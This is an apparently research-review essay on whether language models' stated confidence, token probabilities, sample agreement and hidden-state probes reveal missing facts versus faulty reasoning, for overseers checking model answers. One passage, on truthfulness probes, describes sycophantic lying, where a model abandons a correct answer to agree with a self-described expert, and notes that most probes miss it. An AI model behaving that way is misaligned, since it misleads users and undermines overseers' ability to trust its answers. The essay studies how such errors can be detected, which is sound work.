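The researchers also looked for a direction that predicts errors on the questions a model answers rather than declines. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found one whose activity just before the answer began predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. This is near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range usual for factual questions, so the model still got many answers wrong with little internal sign of uncertainty. In ordinary text, the direction was active on sentences about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

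### Training a model to predict its own success

Two years earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had trained models to make this prediction. Their pre-answer confidence score, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know". They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the label.

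The largest model, with 52 billion weights, did well on new trivia questions. The researchers also tested it on tasks it hadn't trained on, and compared it with a version that had trained on every task except GSM8K, the school maths problems. The AUROC values were:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all tasks except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
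| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Completing stories (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Surprisingly, a model trained on trivia predicted its success better in arithmetic than in trivia, probably because the difficulty of a sum is visible in the question, since long numbers are harder to multiply than short ones. The difficulty of a word problem is less visible, and the AUROC on word problems fell to 0.624. The model's predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated on the new tasks. It was mostly underconfident, and it gave low scores on LAMBADA regardless of the question. On GSM8K, training on more tasks improved calibration but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

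To check that such a model hadn't just learned which questions are hard, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other's, which is evidence of some self-knowledge.

Despite its name, P(IK) estimates success, which can have causes other than knowledge. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100. P(IK) also rose when the prompt for a trivia question included a relevant document, and when the prompt for a maths problem included a hint towards the solution. Both increases are sensible, but the document supplies facts and the hint helps with the steps, so P(IK) combines doubt about facts with doubt about reasoning.

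### Confidence from the same parts as the answer

A model might judge what it knows with separate machinery, or its confidence might come from the same process that produces its answer. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight open models with 2 to 13 billion weights, using five question sets, most of which mainly require recall. They trained probes to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question. Then they damaged parts of each model and checked whether the probe's output changed along with the model's answers.

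One of their methods, causal tracing, uses three runs. The first is normal. In the second, the researchers blank out the name in the question, so the model can't tell whom or what it is about. In the third, they blank it out again but restore the hidden state at one location from the normal run. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.9 normally, 0.1 with the name blanked out and 0.5 after the restoration. The restoration has recovered half of the loss. If confidence and answers come from the same parts, the probe's output should also recover about half of its loss:

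(restored − blanked) ÷ (normal − blanked) should be equal for the answer and the probe

The researchers compared this prediction with results from randomly shuffled locations. It did significantly better in 403 of the 414 cases they could test, and in most cases it explained over 60% of the variation. In another experiment, they switched off one component at a time and compared the fall in accuracy with the change in the probe's output. The two matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, but the match was weaker than in the first experiment, explaining a median of 33% of the variation.

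Some overlap was inevitable because the probe reads the same hidden state that the model uses to compute its next token. The components in the study were also whole layers or parts of layers, each containing many features. The results are therefore compatible with the separate features for known and unknown names in Claude and Gemma, but they are evidence against the idea that the probe relies on an independent check of the answer.

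If confidence comes from the process of recall, a model that strongly recalls the wrong thing should be confident. Teplica and colleagues left most such cases out of the tracing experiment by excluding questions where the model gave the right answer a probability of 5% or less. They do show one, in which the model was confidently wrong about which instrument the jazz musician Terence Blanchard plays. In some cases of this kind, the probe may have been following the path to the wrong answer.

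### Wrong answers that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, a model with nothing stored about a Brenda Johnston may say that she was born in Portland, merely because it is a plausible city. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is producing an associated hallucination, using a link it learned from training text in which his name and the city often appear together.

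The researchers gave 12,293 incomplete factual sentences to two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classified a wrong answer as an associated error if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about one error in six was associated. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since many right answers must also fall below it.

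The researchers then tested five ways of telling right answers from wrong ones, separately for each kind of error. Three were probes that used the hidden state at the name, the attention to the name, or the hidden state at the last token. The other two were the probability of the answer and the number of times people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The AUROC values were:

| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
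|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

All five methods are good at finding answers like Portland. For answers like Chicago, the probability of the answer is no better than chance, and the best probe is above chance but reaches only 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and only weakly reflect whether what it recalls is true.

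Part of the similarity follows from the design. The researchers selected associated errors for their reliance on the subject's name, so these errors would be expected to show the same attention to the name as right answers. They acknowledge this and point to evidence from places the selection didn't directly use. For example, altering the hidden states at the name or at the last token disturbed right answers and associated errors in much the same way, and unassociated errors much less.

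The overlap had a practical effect when the researchers trained Llama to decline questions where it would make an unassociated error and keep its right answers. It then declined 82% of new questions where it would have made an unassociated error, but only 28% of those where it would have made an associated one. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so it was no more likely to decline before an associated error than before a right answer. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them only to 33%.

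Associated errors are also more common on famous subjects. For the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, 5% of Llama's answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, 52% were right, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A detector that caught every unassociated error and nothing else would pass 66 of every 100 answers about the most-viewed subjects, and 14 of those 66 (21%) would be wrong. The common practice of looking up only obscure subjects would miss these errors, because they are about people and places the model seems to know well.

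The study covers short factual completions by two small models that wrote no reasoning first and weren't asked to state their confidence. Larger models store more of the right facts, which should reduce both kinds of error, but the study can't show in what proportion.

### Confident errors on known facts

Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether a model that answered "Chicago" had also stored "Honolulu". *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* covers errors where the model did have the right answer. A model counted as having it if it answered correctly six times out of six. The researchers then asked each question again in a slightly different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the next most likely one, and semantic entropy.

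The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones, yet between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the confident side. Chat training made this worse. About 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the basic version of Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the chat version. Size didn't help within the Gemma 2 family, where the version with 27 billion weights was as certain of its errors as the version with 9 billion, or slightly more so.

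The same facts tend to produce confident errors even when the setting changes. The researchers compared the child's questions with the setting about the weak student Bob and counted how many of the confident errors in either setting occurred in both. For Llama on trivia, with confidence measured by token probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors. If confident errors were just the extremes of a noisy measurement, different questions should produce them in each setting. Something about those facts, or how the model stores them, must therefore be responsible.

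The percentages are shares of errors, and the settings came from research designed to provoke errors. If a model gets 10% of its known facts wrong and 30% of those errors are confident, an overseer who trusts confident answers will accept about three confident errors per 100 questions on those facts. Simhi and colleagues reported a similar range in *HACK*, 9% to 43%, and trained probes to catch these cases. The probes outperformed general methods by only 1% to 5%.

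In these cases a familiarity signal would have been accurate, because the model did know the fact. The answer was wrong anyway.

### Familiarity and unfinished calculations

When a model's hidden states show little sign of recall, it is probably worthwhile for an overseer to have the fact looked up. AUROC values around 0.9 make this a fairly dependable rule for short factual questions. Signs of familiarity are a much weaker reason to skip the lookup, because the model may know the person but not the fact, recall a related fact instead, or have the right fact and fail to use it.

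Familiarity is even less informative about process uncertainty. Suppose a prompt begins "Take silver and gold" and then asks for a calculation with their atomic numbers, 47 and 79. In models of this kind, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "gold" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the sum, the product or 47 to the power of 79. Both elements are familiar in every case, but a mistake is much more likely in some than in others.

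A signal from the end of the question can do better, because by then the model has processed the whole task. Teplica and colleagues trained probes on arithmetic problems with numbers of two to four digits. The probes classified the model's answers as right or wrong with a balanced accuracy of 72% to 98%, compared with 69% to 78% on trivia. If the model answers immediately, it may have completed most of the calculation by the end of the question. The problems were also split equally between addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so a probe could classify many answers correctly by recognising which problems are hard.

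When a model works a problem out in writing, its confidence before it starts can't show which attempts will go wrong. Suppose it multiplies 47 by 79 ten times, reaching 3,713 in eight runs and making a mistake in the other two that leaves the answer 100 too low. The prompt is identical each time, so the hidden state at the end of it is too. The best possible confidence estimate at that point is 0.8 for every run, because the random choices that lead to different answers haven't happened yet. To find the two bad runs, an overseer needs a signal that changes after the mistake.

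## Whether confidence follows errors made during reasoning

A model that estimates its confidence after working through a problem can take its reasoning into account. In the multiplication example, its confidence could be high in the eight good runs and low in the two bad ones. Researchers have looked for this kind of signal in stated percentages, token probabilities and the agreement between runs.

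### Confidence before and after answering

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence as a percentage before and after answering 750 trivia questions, 500 maths questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange and 400 logic puzzles. Kale used three prompts for each question, first asking the model for its chance of solving the problem without attempting it yet, then asking for a solution with step-by-step reasoning, and finally showing the model its own answer and asking how likely it was to be correct.

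| Model and subject | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 → 0.194 | 0.209 → 0.203 | 0.567 → 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 0.381 → 0.315 | 0.366 → 0.330 | 0.719 → 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 → 0.286 | 0.469 → 0.313 | 0.679 → 0.690 |
| Claude, trivia | 0.071 → 0.077 | 0.119 → 0.114 | 0.656 → 0.703 |
| Claude, maths | 0.188 → 0.108 | 0.231 → 0.140 | 0.500 → 0.791 |
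| Claude, logic | 0.341 → 0.472 | 0.316 → 0.456 | 0.767 → 0.695 |

Where the models judge themselves best depends on the measure. Both models have their lowest calibration error on trivia, meaning their confidence percentages are closest to their actual accuracy there. But GPT-5.4's confidence after answering separates right answers from wrong ones better on maths, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.61 on trivia, so an overseer using it to pick out wrong answers would do better on maths.

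The low calibration error on trivia may mostly reflect how many answers were right. A model that gives 90% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of 0.05 on a subject where it gets 85% right, and 0.40 where it gets only half right. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models on five question sets and found that calibration error rose as accuracy fell. For three of the models, the correlation was nearly perfect.

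Answering first made the biggest difference to Claude's confidence on maths. Its percentages ranked the questions no better than chance before it answered, but had an AUROC of 0.79 afterwards, so the worked solution contained a good deal of information about whether the answer was right. On logic, however, Claude's calibration error grew from 0.34 to 0.47. Its AUROC also fell, though the 95% intervals for the two values overlap. Claude's Brier score on logic was 0.46, far worse than the 0.25 a model would get by giving 50% to every question. GPT-5.4's calibration error on logic fell by 0.2 but its AUROC barely moved, probably because it lowered its percentages on all questions without getting better at recognising which answers were wrong.

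Some of the gain on maths could come from truncated answers. Kale capped every output at 450 tokens, a little over 300 words, which is short for a difficult maths problem. A solution that stops before reaching an answer is wrong, and a model that is shown it again can easily detect that. The paper doesn't report how many answers hit the limit.

Kale also tested obscure facts. Translating the questions into Marathi, an Indian language, changed the calibration error by at most about 0.05. But on 201 new questions about local events, taken from Marathi news outlets, the pre-answer calibration error was 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for Claude, and the AUROC was 0.52 and 0.56. The models' confidence before answering barely separated the questions they got right from those they got wrong. When they answered before giving their confidence, the AUROC rose only to 0.58 and 0.62. Kale cautions that the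 local questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways.

### Fabricated facts and faulty reasoning

To see whether confidence differs by type of mistake, two annotators sorted 200 wrong answers from both models into three categories. An answer was a knowledge gap if the model lacked the information or openly hedged between alternatives, hallucinated knowledge if the model confidently invented facts or misused a theorem, and a reasoning failure if the model invented nothing but reasoned badly. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

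Confidence was highest for hallucinated knowledge, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. It was lowest for reasoning failures, with knowledge gaps in between. The change in confidence did not differ significantly among the three types (p = 0.366).

Kale concludes that models partly recognise when they are having difficulty with the reasoning, which seems encouraging for an overseer who worries about process errors. But the categories make the result hard to interpret. The annotators counted an answer as hallucinated knowledge partly because it sounded confident, and as a knowledge gap partly because it hedged. The model then gave its second percentage after reading the same answer, so some of the difference in confidence between these two categories follows from their definitions. The scheme also counts every misused theorem as a knowledge failure, even when the cause is faulty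 reasoning, which removes some confident process errors from the reasoning category.

The types of error are also confounded with subject. Invented facts are likely to be most common in trivia, and reasoning failures in logic and maths. Suppose a model reports 85% confidence on every trivia question and 60% on every puzzle, regardless of what goes wrong. If 80% of its invented facts come from trivia and 80% of its reasoning failures come from puzzles, its average confidence will be 80% for invented facts and 65% for reasoning failures. Comparing errors within one subject would avoid this problem. The cap on length could also distort the comparison if it leaves long solutions unfinished and so lowers the model's confidence in them.

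An overseer also needs to compare confidence in faulty solutions with confidence in sound ones, which a sample of only wrong answers doesn't allow. The closest measure is the AUROC for logic, which was about 0.69 for both models when they gave their confidence after answering. At that value, a wrong answer gets a higher confidence percentage than a right one in roughly three out of ten comparisons.

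### Does longer reasoning help?

Some researchers find that models judge their own answers better after reasoning at length, while others find that models become more confident in wrong answers. Claude's calibration on logic is worse after it answers, which fits the second finding.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with versions of the same models that don't reason at length, using six question sets. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. For example, Qwen3's ECE on trivia was 0.21 without its thinking mode and 0.06 with it. However, the paper lists identical scores for Qwen3's thinking mode and another model, QwQ, on all the question sets. This looks like a copying error, so the results may cover only five models.

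The researchers also cut the traces off at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of their length, and had the model answer at each one. In one trace about ancient Athens, the model answered "Cleisthenes" every time, but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it ruled him out. Across two sets of factual questions, the reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the trace went on, while the other models' calibration did not consistently improve.

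Yoon and colleagues removed different parts of one model's traces to find out which mattered. Removing the alternatives it explored and its backtracking raised its ECE on trivia from 0.04 to 0.16. Removing its discussion of its own confidence had a small effect. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made it overconfident but raised its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84. The hedging therefore made the model's percentages more accurate but did not help it pick out its errors.

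Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. More reasoning improved accuracy and calibration on average, including on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions, where accuracy rose only slightly, calibration error rose much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

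The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues varied how much reasoning models reasoned. When Yoon and colleagues made their models keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve either. The questions also differed. Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models got 69% to 82% of the trivia right, so they had often stored the answer and could check it against other things they knew. On SimpleQA the needed fact is more often missing, and extra reasoning can't supply it but can produce more arguments for a guess.

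Neither study shows that confidence falls when the model makes a mistake in its reasoning. Yoon and colleagues tracked confidence along the trace only for factual questions, because accuracy on those questions stayed fairly stable when they cut the trace short. For maths, they compared only finished answers, and the results were mixed. Thinking raised Qwen3's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.87 on one of two sets of maths questions, but GLM-4 ranked its answers better than its reasoning version did on both sets.

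Yoon and colleagues' explanation for GLM-4 involves a process error. When a non-reasoning model answering multiple-choice questions calculated a number that wasn't among the options, it picked the closest one and lowered its confidence from 95% to 85%. They consider this an unearned advantage, but a result that matches none of the options is good evidence of a mistake. This evidence isn't available for most real questions, and it can't reveal a mistake that leads to one of the wrong options.

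### Confidence in the answer given the trace

Written reasoning can make token probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The models answered once immediately and once after reasoning, and the researchers recorded the probability of the letter each one chose. Reasoning raised this probability for every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration error increased in five of the seven models, and in all seven when the researchers kept only the questions where a model chose the same letter both times.

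The likely reason is that the model predicts the answer letter from everything before it, including its own reasoning. Once a trace has wrongly concluded that 47 × 79 is 3,613, that number is almost certain to come next as the answer. Its probability then measures whether the answer matches the trace, and is only weak evidence that the trace is right. Confidence can rise even when the trace doesn't support the answer. In one example selected by Fu and colleagues, the model had to find the option that is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that all four options were symptoms but still chose the right one, with confidence about 10 percentage points higher than without the reasoning.

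Confidence still carries some information about reasoning errors. In another example, the model gave an option 94% probability after a coherent but wrong argument, while correct reasoning typically led to more than 99%. An overseer would need finely calibrated thresholds to use a difference that small.

### Agreement among samples

Running the problem several times reveals uncertainty that doesn't show in a single trace. If eight traces out of ten end in 3,713 and two in 3,613, each answer looks nearly certain given its own trace, but the share of traces that agree puts confidence in the right answer, 3,713, at 80%. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that in models that answer questions about images, reasoning made the calibration of token probabilities worse in most settings but improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 combinations of model and question set that the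 researchers could compare. Token probability was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of the 16 without reasoning, but agreement was the best-calibrated measure with reasoning.

Agreement works well against random slips. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each run has an independent 30% chance of a slip that leads to the wrong one. The chance that a majority of five runs is right is the chance of three, four or five right runs:

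10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

So five runs raise the success rate from 70% to 84%. The size of the majority is also a useful confidence score:

| Vote | Share of questions | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70% |

With more possible answers, voting usually works better still, because slips tend to lead to different wrong answers that split the opposing vote.

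The calculation fails if the runs share an error, such as a stored value of 78 for gold. If this happened on 10% of questions and the other 90% behaved as in the table, unanimous votes would be right only about 60% of the time, less often than votes of 3 to 2. Even if it happened on only 2% of questions, unanimous votes would be right 88% of the time instead of 99%. A faulty method that the model applies in every run has the same effect, so unanimity doesn't rule out a process error either.

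Grouping the answers by meaning does not solve this. When five answers split 4 to 1, semantic entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50, and when they split 3 to 2 it is about 0.67. When all five agree it is zero, even if they share a false fact. Semantic entropy also does not depend on how each run reached its answer. If one run reaches 3,713 by multiplying correctly and another reaches it through two errors that cancel out, they count as agreeing.

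On factual questions, where shared errors are a particular concern, a related score called semantic uncertainty ranks answers about as well as asking the model for a percentage. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on three question sets. For GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, semantic uncertainty had the lower calibration error in all six comparisons, but each method had the higher AUROC in three. The extra computation for sampling is therefore harder to justify for facts than for calculations, where more of the errors may be random.

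### Uncertainty along the trace

An approach that takes less computation is to follow the model's uncertainty from token to token in a single run. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) did this with five small models of up to eight billion weights. One of its measures was the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The paper summarised how each measure changed over the trace by its average near the start, middle and end, the slope of a straight line fitted to its values, and how closely the values followed that line. A classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the final answer was right.

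The logistic-regression version of this classifier had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on GSM8K maths problems, depending on the model, and 0.52 to 0.80 on ProntoQA logic problems. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in traces that led to right answers. For maths, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach an AUROC of up to 0.80.

That early success is useful for stopping a bad run, but it raises doubts about what the classifier detects. The signal may come before any mistake, in which case it reflects how hard the problem is for the model. Grünefeld and colleagues used one trace per question, so their results can't show whether the classifier detects a hard question or a trace that went wrong. They also always picked the most likely token, so none of the errors came from random sampling.

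Token probabilities should reveal process errors most clearly when the error comes from an unlucky draw. If a model gives the correct next digit a probability of 0.8 and the program happens to draw a wrong digit with a probability of 0.2, the low probability shows where the error occurred. But if the model's method of carrying is faulty, it may give the wrong digit a probability of 0.99, and the probabilities won't reveal the error. An overseer would then need other evidence, such as a signal in the hidden states or a score from a separately trained checker.

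Trace length can also make a confidence signal misleading. Some systems discard traces that contain stretches of low token confidence, on the theory that the reasoning went wrong there. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that, in the traces it examined, much of what this filter detects is length. Other research has found that a reasoning model's shorter traces are more often correct, perhaps because models write more when they are struggling. An overseer could then get much of the filter's benefit by counting tokens. A stricter test of any uncertainty signal would compare right and wrong traces of similar length for the same question.

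### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. Ordinary training on reasoning tasks doesn't encourage this, because it rewards right answers regardless of how sure the model was. STaR, a common method, trains the model on its own successful solutions and discards the rest, so the model never learns what failed solutions look like.

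EPICAR, a training method from Yeom and colleagues, also uses the model's failed solutions. The model still imitates only its successful solutions, but it learns to judge all of them, answering "yes" if the final answer is right and "no" if it is wrong. For the eight-billion-weight version of Qwen3, this raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80 on MATH, a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.72, but the calibration error worsened from 0.22 to 0.36. The model ranked its answers better there, but its confidence matched its actual accuracy less closely. On MATH, weighting each sampled answer's vote by this confidence let ten samples match the accuracy of thirty samples from a model trained with STaR.

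*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains pre-answer and post-answer confidence separately, because the model has different information at the two points. If the model solves a problem in eight out of ten runs, the pre-answer target is 0.8 in every run, while the post-answer target is 1 in the eight successful runs and 0 in the other two. On new maths problems, a seven-billion-parameter model reached a post-answer ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the best method using a single confidence score. Its AUROC rose from 0.64 before the training to 0.81.

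The model also learned to revise its confidence slightly in the right direction. On three question sets unlike its training data, its confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Better calibration didn't always make the model better at ranking right answers above wrong ones by confidence. On GPQA, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.09, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.58. In a larger model with 30 billion parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

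In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used factual questions, some of which require combining several facts. In their first experiment, a model that states confidence p receives a reward of 2p − p² if its answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If its true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore receives 0.36 on average by stating 60%, but only 0.20 by stating 100%. Training with this reward cut the calibration error from 0.38 to 0.05, while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The share of wrong answers with confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

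In the second experiment, the model learned to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was uncertain. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If using the marker doesn't affect the answer, it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, a system that used the marker and a probe to decide when to look something up caught 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before.

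The prompt told the model to use the marker when it was uncertain about a fact, but the reward depended only on the final answer. A model that had every fact but was uncertain about its reasoning would get just as much reward by using the marker. The system would then look up facts the model already had, so a marker that predicts errors well can still lead to the wrong remedy.

All three groups use final answers both to label their training data and to evaluate confidence. Yeom and colleagues begin with an example of a model confidently making a mistake in the last arithmetic step, but they don't test whether confidence falls at the faulty step. If a solution reaches the correct answer of 3,713 through two errors that cancel out, each of these methods counts it as a success and trains the model to be confident in it.

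## What a model's hidden states show about each kind of error

A model's stated confidence and token probabilities can both stay high after a mistake. Its hidden states contain far more information, with thousands of numbers per token at every layer, and some of those numbers might change when a step goes wrong. An overseer with access to them might be able to catch both missing facts and faulty reasoning with one probe, or might need a separate probe for each. If two are needed, comparing their outputs could also help the overseer decide whether to look up a fact or check the reasoning.

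### A probe trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested a very simple probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They saved each model's hidden state at the last token of many trivia questions and compared the averages before right and wrong answers:

w = average before right answers − average before wrong answers

The result, w, is a direction in the space of hidden states. To score a new question, the probe measures how far its hidden state h lies along this direction, starting from the midpoint m between the two averages:

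score = (h − m) · w ÷ (length of w)

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 3) before right answers and (1, −1) before wrong ones. Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new question with the hidden state (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so its score is (3 + 4) ÷ 5 = 1.4. The positive score means the model will probably answer correctly.

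A more flexible probe might have predicted success better, but the researchers wanted to know whether a single direction was enough. They trained it on trivia and tested it on six sets of questions:

| Test questions | AUROC, lowest to highest of the six models |
|---|---|
| New trivia | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68 to 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59 to 0.77 |
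| Single arithmetic operations | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The probe worked on most factual questions but was close to chance on GSM8K. Questions that a model answered with "I don't know" had some of the lowest probe scores, so the probe's direction may overlap with the features for unknown names that make Claude and Gemma decline to answer. A classifier that used only the text of the questions did better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but it did worse on the other factual sets for every model, except for one model on Olympic medals. The hidden states therefore contain information about the model's chances of answering correctly beyond the question's topic.

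Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that models may represent success at recalling facts and success at arithmetic differently. But their probe did as well on single operations, such as 531 times 955, as on trivia, the same pattern Kadavath and colleagues had found. The number of steps seems to matter more than whether the question involves numbers, although the difficulty of a single operation is also easier to see from the question.

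There are two possible reasons for the failure on GSM8K. The model may represent its chances on word problems along a different direction, or it may have no information about them before it does the work. Training a probe on GSM8K itself helps to decide between these. Such a probe classified 65% to 67% of the models' answers correctly, compared with 50% for the probe trained on trivia. (The models solved between 11% and 44% of the problems, so always predicting failure would have been right more than half the time. The reported accuracy therefore probably gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which makes 50% the chance level.)

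So there is some signal before the answer that the trivia probe doesn't detect, but it is weak and may partly reflect how difficult each problem looks. The prompt also showed three example problems, each followed directly by a number, so the models had to answer immediately and could have completed part of the calculation by the last token of the question. The experiment didn't test models that write out their reasoning, which do most of the work after that point.

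### Adding steps to a statement

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied the number of steps directly. They gave four small models true and false statements and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two apart. The simplest factual statements were about which country a city is in. Harder ones combined two such claims or were about a list, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. The arithmetic statements were equations with one, two or three operations.

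In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes could separate true from false statements about one or two cities almost perfectly in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic, they could do this only in much later layers. The same was true of lists of five cities, although these required the same facts as the simple statements. The lists also required counting, which depends on intermediate results that a model needs more layers to compute.

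Early layers can also be misleading. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated ones, such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. They had probably learned whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the wrong result when the sentence contains "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

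Probes trained on problems with few steps failed on problems with more. A probe trained on lists of two cities was almost perfect on such lists but had an AUROC of about 0.6 on lists of five. Most of the drop came with the third city, probably because a model can handle a list of two by checking each fact separately. A probe trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC of about 0.65 on equations with three.

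This may be partly because the models couldn't do the harder tasks. Even a probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUROC of only about 0.75 on them. If a model loses count, its hidden states won't show whether the stated number is right. Poulis and colleagues leave the comparison with the models' own performance to future work. Their probes also classify statements the researchers supplied, whereas an overseer needs to judge the model's own answers.

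Probes trained on arithmetic worked almost perfectly on simple factual statements when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, which suggests a signal shared by the two. Without that question, the probes transferred much less well.

### Can one direction cover both?

A probe can fail to transfer even if the model has a direction that works for both tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Llama-3.3-70B, using five types of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But nearly all of these probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise (AUROC of about 0.55).

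When the researchers trained one probe on all the data together, it did about as well on every set, including sycophantic lying, as the best individual probes. They argue that a model has directions of varying generality, and that a probe trained on one type of statement picks up a mixture of them. If they are right, a probe's failure to transfer shows only that training didn't find the general direction, so it isn't evidence of separate signals.

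The argument also affects how to interpret angles between probes. Researchers often compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions from their smaller question sets were mostly close to right angles. Ying and colleagues point out that hidden states vary a great deal along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, which can't affect a probe's decisions but do affect the cosine. They therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data:

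similarity of a and b = aᵀΣb ÷ √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity of these directions is (100 − 1) ÷ (100 + 1), or 0.98, and probes using them would rank almost all examples the same way. Across pairs of data sets, weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

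The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a common signal than it seems, because a single direction can add two separate signals. Suppose one number in the hidden state is 3 higher on average when the model has its facts right, regardless of its calculation, and another is 3 higher on average when the calculation is right, regardless of the facts. Both vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

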